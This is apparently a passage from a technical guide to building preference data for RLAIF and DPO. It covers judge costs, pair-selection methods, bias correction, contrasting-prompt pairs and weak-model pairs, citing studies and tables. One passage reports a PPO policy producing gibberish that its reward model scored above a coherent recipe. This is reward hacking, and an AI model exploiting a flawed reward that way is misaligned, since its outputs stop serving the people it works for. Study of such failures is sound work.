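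Combining human and AI labels doesn't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds of label and another on human labels alone, then compared the resulting policies. The policy from the combined labels beat SFT 71% of the time, and the policy from human labels alone beat it 74% of the time. That difference is small enough to be chance, and raters liked the two policies about equally in a direct comparison. A project that already has human labels for its task may therefore gain little from buying AI labels too. Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then having people label responses from the improved policy.

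People who compare responses for harmlessness have to read harmful material, and the price of a label also leaves out the effect on them. Two worked examples in Lee and colleagues' prompt for this task involve embezzlement and planting ransomware, and other prompts can be much more disturbing. In Constitutional AI, using a judge spared people from reading more than 365,000 responses to prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. This may be a better reason to use AI labels for harmlessness than the money they save. It doesn't remove the exposure entirely, because people still wrote many of those prompts and tested the finished models. Anyone planning a harmlessness dataset should budget for supporting these people and limit how much of the material each of them sees.

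A hypothetical budget for a small project shows how the costs compare. The policy generates both responses for each of 20,000 preference pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges each pair twice, once in each order. Sol writes 1,000 tokens per call, billed at the standard rate.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing 40,000 responses on rented GPUs | $30 |
| Trying four judge prompts on 300 pairs | $60 |
| Judging 20,000 pairs | $930 |
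| Three human labels for each of 300 validation pairs | $600 |
| 800 human comparisons of the trained policy | $540 |
| 40 hours of staff time on criteria and audits, at $60 an hour | $2,400 |
| Total | $4,560 |

Human work makes up more than three quarters of this total. At this scale, moving to a cheaper judge saves at most about $1,000, and extra hours of auditing could easily cancel that saving if the labels are worse. If the amount of human work stays fixed as the dataset grows, judging the pairs costs as much as the human work at about 76,000 pairs, or at about 1.3 million with Luna as the judge.

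## Getting more from fewer judge calls

Once a dataset is large enough for the judge to cost more than the people, it is worth making fewer or cheaper judge calls. A developer can choose which pairs to label, compare only some of the responses to each prompt, or correct a cheap judge with a small number of better labels. Some methods that researchers call data-efficient only shorten the training and still need every label first.

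### Choosing pairs that the policy can't rank

A policy trained with DPO already contains a rough reward for any response, namely the log ratio between its own probability for the response and the starting model's. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used this reward to choose pairs before paying for labels:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, which form 28 possible pairs.
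2. The code computes the log ratio for every response. The difference between two log ratios is the pair's margin.
3. For each prompt, the code keeps the pair with the smallest margin.
4. Across all prompts, it keeps the half with the smallest margins and sends only those pairs for labelling.

If three responses have log ratios of 4.1, 3.9 and −2.0, the first two form the closest pair, with a margin of 0.2. The policy barely distinguishes between them, so a label should be informative. The selection takes no judge calls, but the policy has to generate 16 responses for every labelled pair instead of 2, because the last step drops half the prompts.

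Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B over three rounds, each with 10,000 new prompts and 5,000 labels. The policy trained on pairs with small margins improved in every round, while one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. In single-round tests, choosing the pairs with the largest margins was worse than choosing at random. Three rounds with 15,000 labels in total also beat a single round that used all 30,000 prompts. Each new round also used fresh responses from a better policy, so selection doesn't explain all of that last result.

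The test did not account for judge errors, because it took its labels from a small reward model, PairRM, and treated them as the truth. Real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. *Curriculum-RLAIF* had Llama-3.3-70B label 500 pairs of summaries at each of four levels of human confidence, and the model was less accurate on pairs that people had been less sure about. Choosing pairs with small margins therefore tends to send a judge the pairs it is most likely to mislabel.

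### Spending 10,000 calls at random or by selection

Suppose a developer has 10,000 judge calls and uses two per pair, one for each order of the responses. That is enough for 5,000 pairs, however the developer chooses them. The percentages below are invented, except for the policy's 55% accuracy on close pairs, which is about what Yang and colleagues measured.

| | Random pairs | Smallest margins |
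|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Responses written | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Pairs judged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Dropped because the swap changed the winner | 900 (18%) | 1,750 (35%) |
| Labels kept | 4,100 | 3,250 |
| Labels that agree with people | 3,200 (78%) | 2,280 (70%) |
| Pairs the policy already ranks correctly | 2,420 (59%) | 1,790 (55%) |
| Difference between the last two rows | 780 | 490 |

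The last row roughly measures how much the policy can learn from the labels. It equals the number of pairs on which the label is right and the policy wrong, minus the number on which the label is wrong and the policy right. On these figures, random pairs are the better choice. With perfect labels and no dropped pairs, as in the PairRM experiment, selected pairs would score higher, at 2,250 compared with 2,050 for random pairs.

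The result depends on how accurately the judge labels close pairs. Here, its labels would have to match human labels on 79% of the selected pairs before selection was worthwhile. A pilot can measure this agreement, but only if it samples from the selected pairs.

GPT-5.6 Sol with long reasoning costs 2.3 cents per call, so judging costs about $230 whether the pairs are random or selected. At the earlier project's rate for rented GPUs, generating the responses costs about $8 for random pairs and $60 for selected ones.

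### Selecting for quality as well as closeness

Two responses can have similar scores because both are good or because both are bad. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, argue that of these pairs, only those with two good responses are worth labelling. They score every response and compute the mean and variance of the scores for each prompt. They drop the third of prompts with the highest variance, then keep the half of the rest with the higher means, which is a third of the data. A prompt whose two responses score 0.90 and 0.86 could be kept, while one with scores of 0.34 and 0.30 has the same variance but would probably be dropped.

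If a judge rates every response, those ratings are already enough to form the labels, so selection reduces only the amount of training. The paper's main method scores responses without a judge. GPT-4o writes one reference answer per prompt, and a small embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers. A response's score is its cosine similarity to the reference, which is close to 1 when the two texts are similar in meaning.

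A reference answer costs about half a cent. Lee, Kim and colleagues compare this with $0.67 for a human label, but GPT-4o can judge a pair in both orders, with short rationales, for about the same half cent. For the 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts in their experiment, with one pair per prompt, the totals would be:

| Who supplies the labels | Label everything | Write references, then label a third |
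|---|---|---|
| People, at $0.67 per pair | $13,100 | $4,400 |
| GPT-4o, at 0.54 cents per pair | $106 | $133 |

Selecting by reference answers therefore saves money when people or expensive judges supply the labels, but costs more than labelling everything when the judge is cheap.

Training results also depend on the algorithm. The table gives Llama-3-8B's win rates against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and doesn't need the starting model.

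| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Selected third | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All pairs | 18.2% | 17.5% |

With DPO, the selected third did nearly as well as all the data. With SimPO, it did much better than all the data, but a random third barely changed the model, so the SimPO settings may have been a poor fit for ordinary data. On Mistral-7B with DPO, the selected third scored 6.7% and a random third 6.8%. On a smaller dataset with human labels, no subset was clearly better than the others. The paper also reports the best result observed during each training run, which inflates every method's score. Selecting a third to label looks reasonable for DPO, but the claim that it beats the full dataset depends mainly on the SimPO results.

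On about 5,200 human-labeled pairs, the response that people preferred had the higher similarity score about 68% of the time. That accuracy is too low for the scores to replace a good judge. Errors matter less when the scores are only used to select prompts, because a wrongly selected prompt wastes a judge call but doesn't create a wrong label.

A developer could also use similarity scores to limit second judge calls to pairs where those scores conflict strongly with the judge's. For example, one UltraFeedback prompt asks for only the name of the singer of "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 had given 2.75 to the correct answer, LaVern Baker, and 3.25 to a response that answered "Cher" and then went on to another question. The similarity scores were 1.0 for the correct answer and 0.22 for the other response.

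### Comparing eight responses without judging 28 pairs

A pipeline that keeps only the best and worst response to each prompt doesn't need to compare every pair. In a tournament, the judge first compares the responses in pairs. It then compares the winners with one another, keeping the better response each time until only the best remains, and compares the losers in the same way, keeping the worse. With eight responses, this takes four comparisons in the first round, three among the winners and three among the losers, or ten in all.

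In a circular comparison, the judge compares each response with the next one, and the last with the first. With a fixed reference, it compares every response with the same outside answer. Both methods need one comparison per response.

| Responses per prompt | Every pair | Tournament for best and worst | Circle or fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 22 | 16 |

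Shi and colleagues compared all ten pairs among five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, for a total of 600,000 comparisons. They could have found the best and worst responses with six comparisons per prompt, or 360,000 in total. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these figures.

A tournament is less reliable than comparing every pair, because one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best of eight responses wins all three of its comparisons only 51% of the time. The resulting preference pair can still be useful, because the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and the two don't have to be the best and worst of the eight.

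A circle handles position bias because each response appears once in first place and once in second. A judge that always picked the first response would give every response one win and one loss. But the scores are coarse, since a response can only have zero, one or two wins. With an error-free judge and responses in random order, about a third of the responses would win twice. A response with two wins would still be better than one with no wins at least 95% of the time, so the two would usually make a sound pair.

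A fixed reference separates responses only if it is of middling quality. If it beats all eight or loses to all eight, the comparisons don't show which responses are better unless the judge also gives probabilities. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses reference comparisons during training. At each step, the policy writes one response per prompt, the starting model writes two, and a judge compares the policy's response with each of them. This takes two comparisons per prompt instead of the three needed to compare every pair, but like direct RLAIF, the method needs new judge calls throughout training.

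The judge can also score the eight responses separately and then compare only the highest and lowest, in both orders. This takes ten calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. It also reduces the harm from tied or slightly wrong scores, because the final comparison can reject a bad pair. In Landesberg's pilots, scoring responses separately was better than comparing them for finding the best of four, which is another reason to try this method before a tournament.

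### Correcting a cheap judge with a few better labels

Mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels doesn't remove the judge's bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. Xia and colleagues use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The judge labels the whole dataset, including a small set of pairs that people have also labelled. Their debiased version of DPO then minimises

loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the person's label)

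The second average runs over the pairs that people labelled. If the judge and the person agree on a pair, their labels give the same loss and the pair contributes nothing. Suppose that, for the South African pair, the person prefers the Ramaphosa response, the judge prefers "Jacob Zuma", and the policy favours the Ramaphosa response by a scaled gap of 0.5. The DPO loss is 0.97 with the judge's label and 0.47 with the person's, so the correction subtracts 0.5. Widening the gap lowers the loss further, so training moves the policy towards the person's preference.

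With 10,000 AI-labelled pairs and 500 human-labelled ones, each disagreement has at least 20 times the influence of an ordinary AI-labelled pair, so careless human labels are especially harmful. The formula also implies that the push on these pairs never weakens, however wide the gap becomes, so a large model trained for too long could overfit them.

The weight w adjusts for human-labelled responses that came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the product of two ratios, one for each response in the pair. Each ratio is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled data would write the response, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled data would. These ratios are hard to estimate and can become extreme for long responses. Drawing the human sample at random from the pairs the judge is already labelling is much simpler, because every weight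 is then 1.

The theory also assumes that the policy can represent the human reward, that the set of possible policies isn't too complex, and that the judge and people don't disagree too often. Under these assumptions, the part of the error that comes from the human sample scales with the square root of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the number of human labels. At 20% disagreement, 500 human labels would make this part of the error about as small as 2,500 would without the judge. This is only a guide to how the error scales. A random sample of 500 will also contain few examples of a rare problem, so if 2% of the prompts are medical, only about ten human labels will cover them.

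In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the human labels at random to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. A more realistic experiment used a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters as the judge and a 30-billion-parameter one in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. These are the win rates for single-turn dialogue at a low sampling temperature:

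| Labels used for training | Random flips | Real weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Mixed, ordinary DPO | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Mixed, with the correction | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| All correct | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 92% of the gap between ordinary DPO and fully correct labels when the errors were random, but only 60% with the real judge. The 60% figure is the better guide, because real judges make systematic errors. Neither experiment includes a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with correct labels, so the results don't show how much the other four fifths added. Models rather than people judged all the responses.

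The correction can reduce the number of expensive calls, though not the total number. The Qwen3 experiment is close to this use. At the long-reasoning prices given earlier, labelling 100,000 pairs with GPT-6 Astra would cost $11,700. Labelling them all with GPT-5.6 Luna and also labelling a random fifth with Astra would cost about $2,600. The resulting policy would probably be somewhat worse, and it would inherit any bias that Astra shares with Luna.

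### Sending difficult pairs to people

A developer can also route pairs, using the judge by default and sending a pair to a person when the judge is likely to be wrong. The simplest signal is a verdict that changes when the two responses swap places. Suppose this happens on 1,800 of 10,000 pairs, and the judge is right on half of those and 85% of the rest. Having people label 500 of the pairs where the verdict changed would fix about 250 errors, compared with about 107 for 500 random pairs.

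Dropping the unstable pairs is even cheaper than routing them to people, so routing makes sense mainly when prompts are scarce or when the difficult pairs cover something the policy needs to learn. Routing can also be based on question type, with people labelling the types on which a pilot shows the judge to be unreliable. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-3.5 was unreliable on multiple-choice questions.

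Routing won't catch errors that the judge makes confidently, such as a consistent preference for longer responses. A developer also can't use the routed pairs directly as the human sample in the bias correction, because they contain far more disagreements than the rest of the data and would overstate the judge's error rate. With 500 human labels, they could use 200 on random pairs to measure the bias and 300 on difficult ones.

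### Training on easy pairs first

*Curriculum-RLAIF* uses the judge for only a quarter of its pairs. For the other three quarters, it prompts a model to write deliberately good or bad responses, so the better one should be known in advance. The reward model trains in four stages:

1. A deliberately good response against a deliberately bad one.
2. An ordinary response against a deliberately bad one.
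3. A deliberately good response against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary responses, with a label from Llama-3.3-70B.

This saves three quarters of the judge calls. The stages follow from how each pair was made, so nobody has to measure its difficulty. The assumed order is sometimes wrong. In pairs that included an ordinary response, GPT-4o preferred the supposedly worse response 4% to 9% of the time for Llama-3-8B and 11% to 15% of the time for the smaller Gemma-1-2B.

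The paper also tested the same pairs in other orders, which makes it possible to separate the saving in calls from the effect of the order. GPT-4o compared each trained Llama-3-8B policy with the base model:

| Pairs and order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs judged | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| A quarter judged, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| A quarter judged, stages shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
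| A quarter judged, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

With the stages shuffled, the dataset that needed fewer judge calls did about as well as a fully judged one of the same size, so the gain over full judging came from the order of the stages. Ending on pairs of ordinary responses may help because they most resemble what the policy writes during reinforcement learning. The pattern was similar for models with 2 and 32 billion parameters, but GPT-4o was the only evaluator of these policies, and the paper doesn't test whether the order helps DPO.

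### Filtering after the labels exist

*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the training data much further but saves no judge calls. It measures how often each token appears across all the chosen responses and subtracts how often it appears across all the rejected ones. For each example, the code multiplies every token's difference by the average log-probability the model gives that token, then sums the results. A low total means the model gives little probability to the tokens favoured in the chosen responses, so it should have more to learn from the example.

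Training uses only the 5% of examples with the lowest totals, and the loss includes an extra term that raises the total. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, training time fell from 48 hours 51 minutes to 3 hours 11 minutes. With DPO, the average score from a separate reward model rose from 70.6 to 72.7, and filtering without the extra term reached 72.4. Another filtering method that kept the same amount of data reached 70.5.

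Word counts suit preferences that show up in vocabulary, such as a polite tone. They reveal much less about whether an answer is correct, because a right answer and a wrong one may differ only in a name, such as "Ramaphosa" or "Zuma", that would hardly affect the counts across a whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues don't establish how many labelled pairs the counts need. If a few thousand are enough, a developer could label those first and use the counts to choose the next pairs for the judge, but the paper doesn't test this.

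## Making pairs whose better response is known in advance

Three quarters of the pairs in *Curriculum-RLAIF* needed no judge, because the researchers had asked a model for good or bad responses. A developer can label a whole dataset the same way. They generate two responses to each prompt under different conditions, such as different instructions or models of different sizes, and mark the one from the better condition as chosen.

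These labels are correct only on average. If the better condition produces the better response 80% of the time, about 80% of the labels are right, and nothing in the data shows which ones are wrong. But the developer can choose conditions that are far apart, which widens the quality gap and makes the labels more reliable than they would be for two samples from the same policy.

The main risk is that the conditions differ in other ways. If the better condition produces longer or more formal responses, the chosen responses will be longer or more formal across the whole dataset, and the policy will also learn to write that way.

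### One model with two prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had the same model write both responses. For harmlessness, they inserted a short description just before the colon that opens the assistant's turn, using "(harmless, helpful response)" in one prompt and "(harmful, unhelpful response)" in the other. They labelled the response to the first prompt as chosen and the response to the second as rejected. The model was an early LLaMA without any chat training, so it continued the text in the way the description suggested.

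The team wrote 16 such pairs of descriptions to match the 16 principles in Constitutional AI, and the code drew one at random each time. Helpfulness needed only one pair, "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)". For the third task, outlining a story from a premise, one prompt began an outline "with some interesting twists and turns" and the other "a very generic outline". Two more pairs covered formatting and relevance to the premise.

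Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The good prompt should be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. They found that the second rule often deserves more attention, because the method strongly amplifies small hints. When their prompts mentioned politeness, the policy quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

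One of the paper's examples shows the advantage of contrasting prompts over sampling twice from an ordinary prompt. A user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. With the ordinary prompt, both responses went along with the request, and a LLaMA-7B judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than its scores for most pairs. With the contrasting prompts, one response called the claim a bad idea and warned of the consequences, while the other began "By all means, please do".

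The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLAIF. The team built about 40,000 pairs per task, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B. They compared the result with a policy trained on ordinary pairs labelled by a judge. The same model wrote the responses for both methods and judged the ordinary pairs. They ran everything twice, once with LLaMA-7B as that model and once with LLaMA-30B.

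They also tested the labels more directly. They kept the pairs from the contrasting prompts, discarded the original labels, and had the judge label the pairs again. The two policies in this comparison differed only in how the better response in each pair was chosen.

| Task | RLCD against RLAIF, 7B | Same, 30B | Original labels against judge's labels, 7B | Same, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 4.71 | 86.0% | 54.6% |
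| Helpfulness | 5.88 | 4.51 | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 4.76 | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The first two results columns show average scores from people who compared 200 pairs of responses per task, on a scale where 4.5 is a tie and 8 is the best score. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels.

With the 7B model, the original labels were far better than the judge's. A model that small could write a bad response on request much more reliably than it could recognise one. With the 30B model, the two kinds of label were about equally good for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the judge's were better for outlines. The outline result is uncertain because GPT-4 preferred the ordinary RLAIF policy's outlines to RLCD's in 64% of comparisons, while people slightly preferred RLCD's.

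However, these judges were very weak. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on the 7B judge's labels matched human preferences only 35.6% of the time, and the 30B judge's reached 45.7%, both worse than guessing. RLCD's reward models reached 52.4% and 55.9%, which isn't much better than guessing. Adding the worked examples from Constitutional AI to the 30B judge's prompt raised its reward model's agreement to 57.0%. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy less harmful than RLCD's in 58% of comparisons, but less helpful in 57%, because the policy gave many users the same stock reply.

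The experiment is therefore a good reason to use contrasting prompts when no competent judge is available, but a weak one when developers can use a judge like GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues didn't test DPO or models above 30 billion parameters. A current chat model may refuse to write the harmful response, so a developer might need a base model to produce it.

Training on the rejected responses as well as the good ones apparently helped on at least two of the three tasks. Yang and colleagues trained another policy by SFT on the good responses alone. With pairs from the 7B model, people preferred RLCD's policy to this one by 5.73 to 3.27 for helpfulness and 5.67 to 3.33 for outlines, but the two tied on harmlessness.

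### Revisions and demonstrations

A draft and its revision have much more in common than two responses written separately from contrasting prompts. For SFT, Constitutional AI used only the revised responses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) uses both versions in a method called CLAIR. The policy writes a response, and a stronger model revises it for clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

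The revision keeps most of the draft, so the two responses differ mainly where the stronger model improved the text. On two measures of textual similarity, the responses in CLAIR's pairs were much closer to each other than those in the other methods' pairs. This limits what the policy can learn by accident, though if the reviser habitually adds headings or caveats, the policy would still learn that habit.

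Revising a response can cost about as much as judging a pair. Suppose the prompt and the instructions take 200 tokens each and a response takes 400. GPT-4o would charge about 0.6 cents to read a draft and write a revision, and about the same to compare two responses in both orders with one-word verdicts. With revision, the developer pays for a better response instead of a more certain label. This is reasonable if the policy rarely writes a good response by itself, because a judge can only choose among the policy's samples.

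Many developers already have a set of demonstrations from SFT, and these can serve as chosen responses without any new calls to a stronger model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version SPIN. It works in rounds:

1. The policy answers prompts from its own SFT dataset.
2. The code marks the dataset's response as chosen and the policy's as rejected.
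3. The policy trains on these pairs with a loss much like DPO's.
4. The updated policy writes new rejected responses for the next round.

One of their prompts is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response includes a caveat about having no current data and tentatively gives buses as the answer. The policy's response gives a figure of 55% for cars and a precise figure for public transport. The label marks the more cautious response as better, which may be a good lesson, but nobody checked whether buses are more popular than cars.

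Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral and used 50,000 prompts from its SFT data. More SFT on the same data left the model's scores flat or lowered them. SPIN raised the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks, from 58.14 to 63.16, about as high as that of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. The paper describes the responses in its dataset, UltraChat, as human, but ChatGPT wrote the conversations. The result therefore shows that the policy could learn more from a stronger model's text than it had learned through SFT.

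The dataset also limits how much SPIN can improve the policy. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the policy's responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's. As the policy approaches that point, more of its responses will be at least as good as the demonstrations, so the labels become less accurate with each round. SPIN is therefore useful mainly to a developer with excellent demonstrations that the policy can't yet match.

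### Contrasting models

The chosen and rejected responses can also come from two different models. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used this approach to train an assistant called ALMoST with very little human labelling and no output from commercial models. They assumed that larger models write better responses and that more and better example conversations in the prompt also help. Five versions of LLaMA answered 10,000 prompts, in this assumed order of quality:

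1. 30 billion parameters, with three conversations that the team had written for the purpose.
2. 30 billion, with five conversations from an existing set.
3. 13 billion, with three from the existing set.
4. 7 billion, with three from the existing set.
5. 7 billion, with one from the existing set.

The assumed order was often wrong for individual responses, so the team filtered the pairs. One filter dropped responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and most pairs whose chosen response was unusually short, because these were often failed generations. The other kept a pair only if a reward model trained on answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also scored the chosen response higher. Five responses to each of 10,000 prompts can form 100,000 pairs, but only about 13,000 went into the final dataset.

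The reward model trained on those pairs matched human preferences for helpfulness 65.2% of the time. Without the first filter, which used simple rules about length and stock phrases, its accuracy fell to 55.5%, worse than always choosing the longer response (59.4%). Without the StackExchange filter, which used a second reward model, it fell only to 63.3%. Training on about 12,000 human-labelled pairs also gave 65.2%, and training on the full human dataset of about 44,000 gave 71.8%.

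Kim and colleagues also checked their assumptions by having GPT-4 compare several versions of LLaMA with Alpaca-7B, 160 times each. The 30B model won 39 times when prompted with the existing conversations. When prompted with conversations that the team had written, the 7B model won 52 times and the 30B model won 77 times. Model size was therefore a good guide to quality only when the prompts were the same. A developer who contrasts two models should give both the same prompt, or the prompt may reverse the intended order.

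Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, built pairs from the responses of commercial models whose ranking was already well established. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, GPT-4's responses beat ChatGPT's 83.5% of the time and the older InstructGPT's 95.3%. ChatGPT's responses beat InstructGPT's 89.4% of the time. These win rates are also rough estimates of the share of labels that would be right for each combination of models.

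The team trained LLaMA-7B with DPO on each combination, using 52,000 instructions. Much of the material already existed, since InstructGPT's and GPT-4's responses to these instructions were public. These are the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval against a LLaMA model that had learned from ChatGPT's responses by SFT:

| Chosen over rejected | Labels likely to be right | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
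| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |

The combination with the widest gap did best. GPT-4 over ChatGPT did better than ChatGPT over InstructGPT despite having more wrong labels, so the quality of the chosen responses mattered as well as label accuracy.

Plain SFT on GPT-4's responses reached 61.2%, slightly more than any of these DPO runs. This fits Sharma and colleagues' objection to RLAIF, that imitating the stronger model may work just as well. Xu and colleagues partly answer the objection with an experiment on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already learned from GPT-4's responses. One copy got more SFT on GPT-4's responses, and the other got DPO on pairs with GPT-4's response preferred to InstructGPT's. The DPO copy won 55.8% of comparisons with the SFT copy, a statistically significant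 difference, though GPT-4 was the only evaluator. Both copies trained on GPT-4's responses, so the advantage probably came from the contrast with InstructGPT.

The same kind of pair worked badly for training a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained one on pairs built from the 52,000 instructions and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against it. The policy won none of its comparisons. When asked to make a fried rice recipe vegan, it wrote gibberish that received a reward of 34.6, higher than the 22.2 for a coherent recipe from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. A reward model can label such pairs correctly just by recognising which model wrote each response, but its rewards are then a poor measure of quality for text that neither model would write.

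RLCD's reward models didn't fail this way, perhaps because one model wrote both responses and the prompts differed by only a few words. Pairs from two different models look safer with DPO than with a separate reward model.

### Choosing a 3B model's responses over a 1.5B model's

In the experiments with GPT-4, the chosen responses came from a model far stronger than the policy. Geng and colleagues' "delta learning hypothesis" is that a policy can improve even when the chosen response is no better than what it already writes, if that response is paired with a worse one. SFT on the chosen response alone should do nothing or make the policy worse.

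To test this at full scale, they replaced Tülu 3's preference data and kept everything else. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the same prompts, 264,806 after removing duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one. No judge scored the responses. They then trained the policy on the pairs with DPO.

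| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |

A difference of 0.4 points is too small to show that the unjudged pairs are better, but they did at least as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower on average (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's). The recipe also worked on another base model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own judged data. The Allen Institute for AI later adopted the idea for its Olmo 3 models.

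The saving is large. GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, and generating the small models' responses took about 6% of the original computation. The two Qwen models generated about 390 million tokens in total. At the hypothetical rate of 5,000 tokens a second on a $10-an-hour machine, generating them would take about 22 hours and cost about $220.

Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same pairs, to see how much difference a judge would have made. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of them. A policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for one trained on the original labels, so changing about a fifth of the labels barely affected the average. Part of the gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, which penalises long responses. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per response on that test, probably because GPT-4o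 prefers longer answers.

RLCD's relabelling test with a 7B judge gave a very different result, but that judge did worse than guessing on harmlessness. With Qwen's pairs, both sources of labels were reasonably good, and most pairs had a clear enough winner for the two sources to agree.

"Weak" needs some care here, too. Qwen 3B's average score (57.5) is almost the same as the starting policy's (57.2), but the two models are good at different things:

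| Benchmark | Policy before | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 44.2 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 31.7 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 14.1 | 62.0 |

Qwen 3B is twice as good as the policy at competition maths, so the gain there could come from strong chosen responses. IFEval is better evidence for the hypothesis, because training on the Qwen pairs raised the policy's score by 7.3 points even though Qwen 3B scored below it. PopQA and DROP also improved slightly. The Llama pairs are another clear case, since training on them raised the policy's school maths score from 76.0 to 81.5, and Llama 3B itself scored 75.7.

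### Why two weak responses can help

A deliberately simple experiment isolates the effect. Geng and colleagues pretended that a response's quality was its number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average. They then trained it on responses with two or three headings, fewer than it already wrote:

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
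| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards its examples, so it wrote fewer headings. In the DPO pairs, the chosen response had one more heading than the rejected one. The model generalised this far beyond three headings and eventually turned nearly every word into a heading.

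The result also illustrates a danger of preference pairs, which indicate the direction in which to change a policy but not how far to go. Going further is fine if the direction is correctness, but few other qualities improve without limit. If the chosen responses in a dataset are always slightly longer or more cautious, training on them could produce a policy whose responses are extremely long or cautious.

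Two more experiments tested general response quality. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B trained to prefer its own responses over those of Llama 3.2 3B, so the chosen responses were no better than what it could already write. This raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. In the second, Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

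These gains are about half a point, far below the 6.2 points in the Tülu 3 experiment. Meta had already put its Llama chat models through preference training, while the Tülu model had only been through SFT. Much of the Tülu model's gain may come from getting its first round of preference training, which seems to work with many kinds of reasonable pairs.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input is a point in a high-dimensional space, and each model is a direction in that space. The model assigns one label to inputs on the side it points toward and the other label to the rest. One direction classifies every input correctly, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and that one. Accuracy is 80% at 36 degrees and 50% at a right angle.

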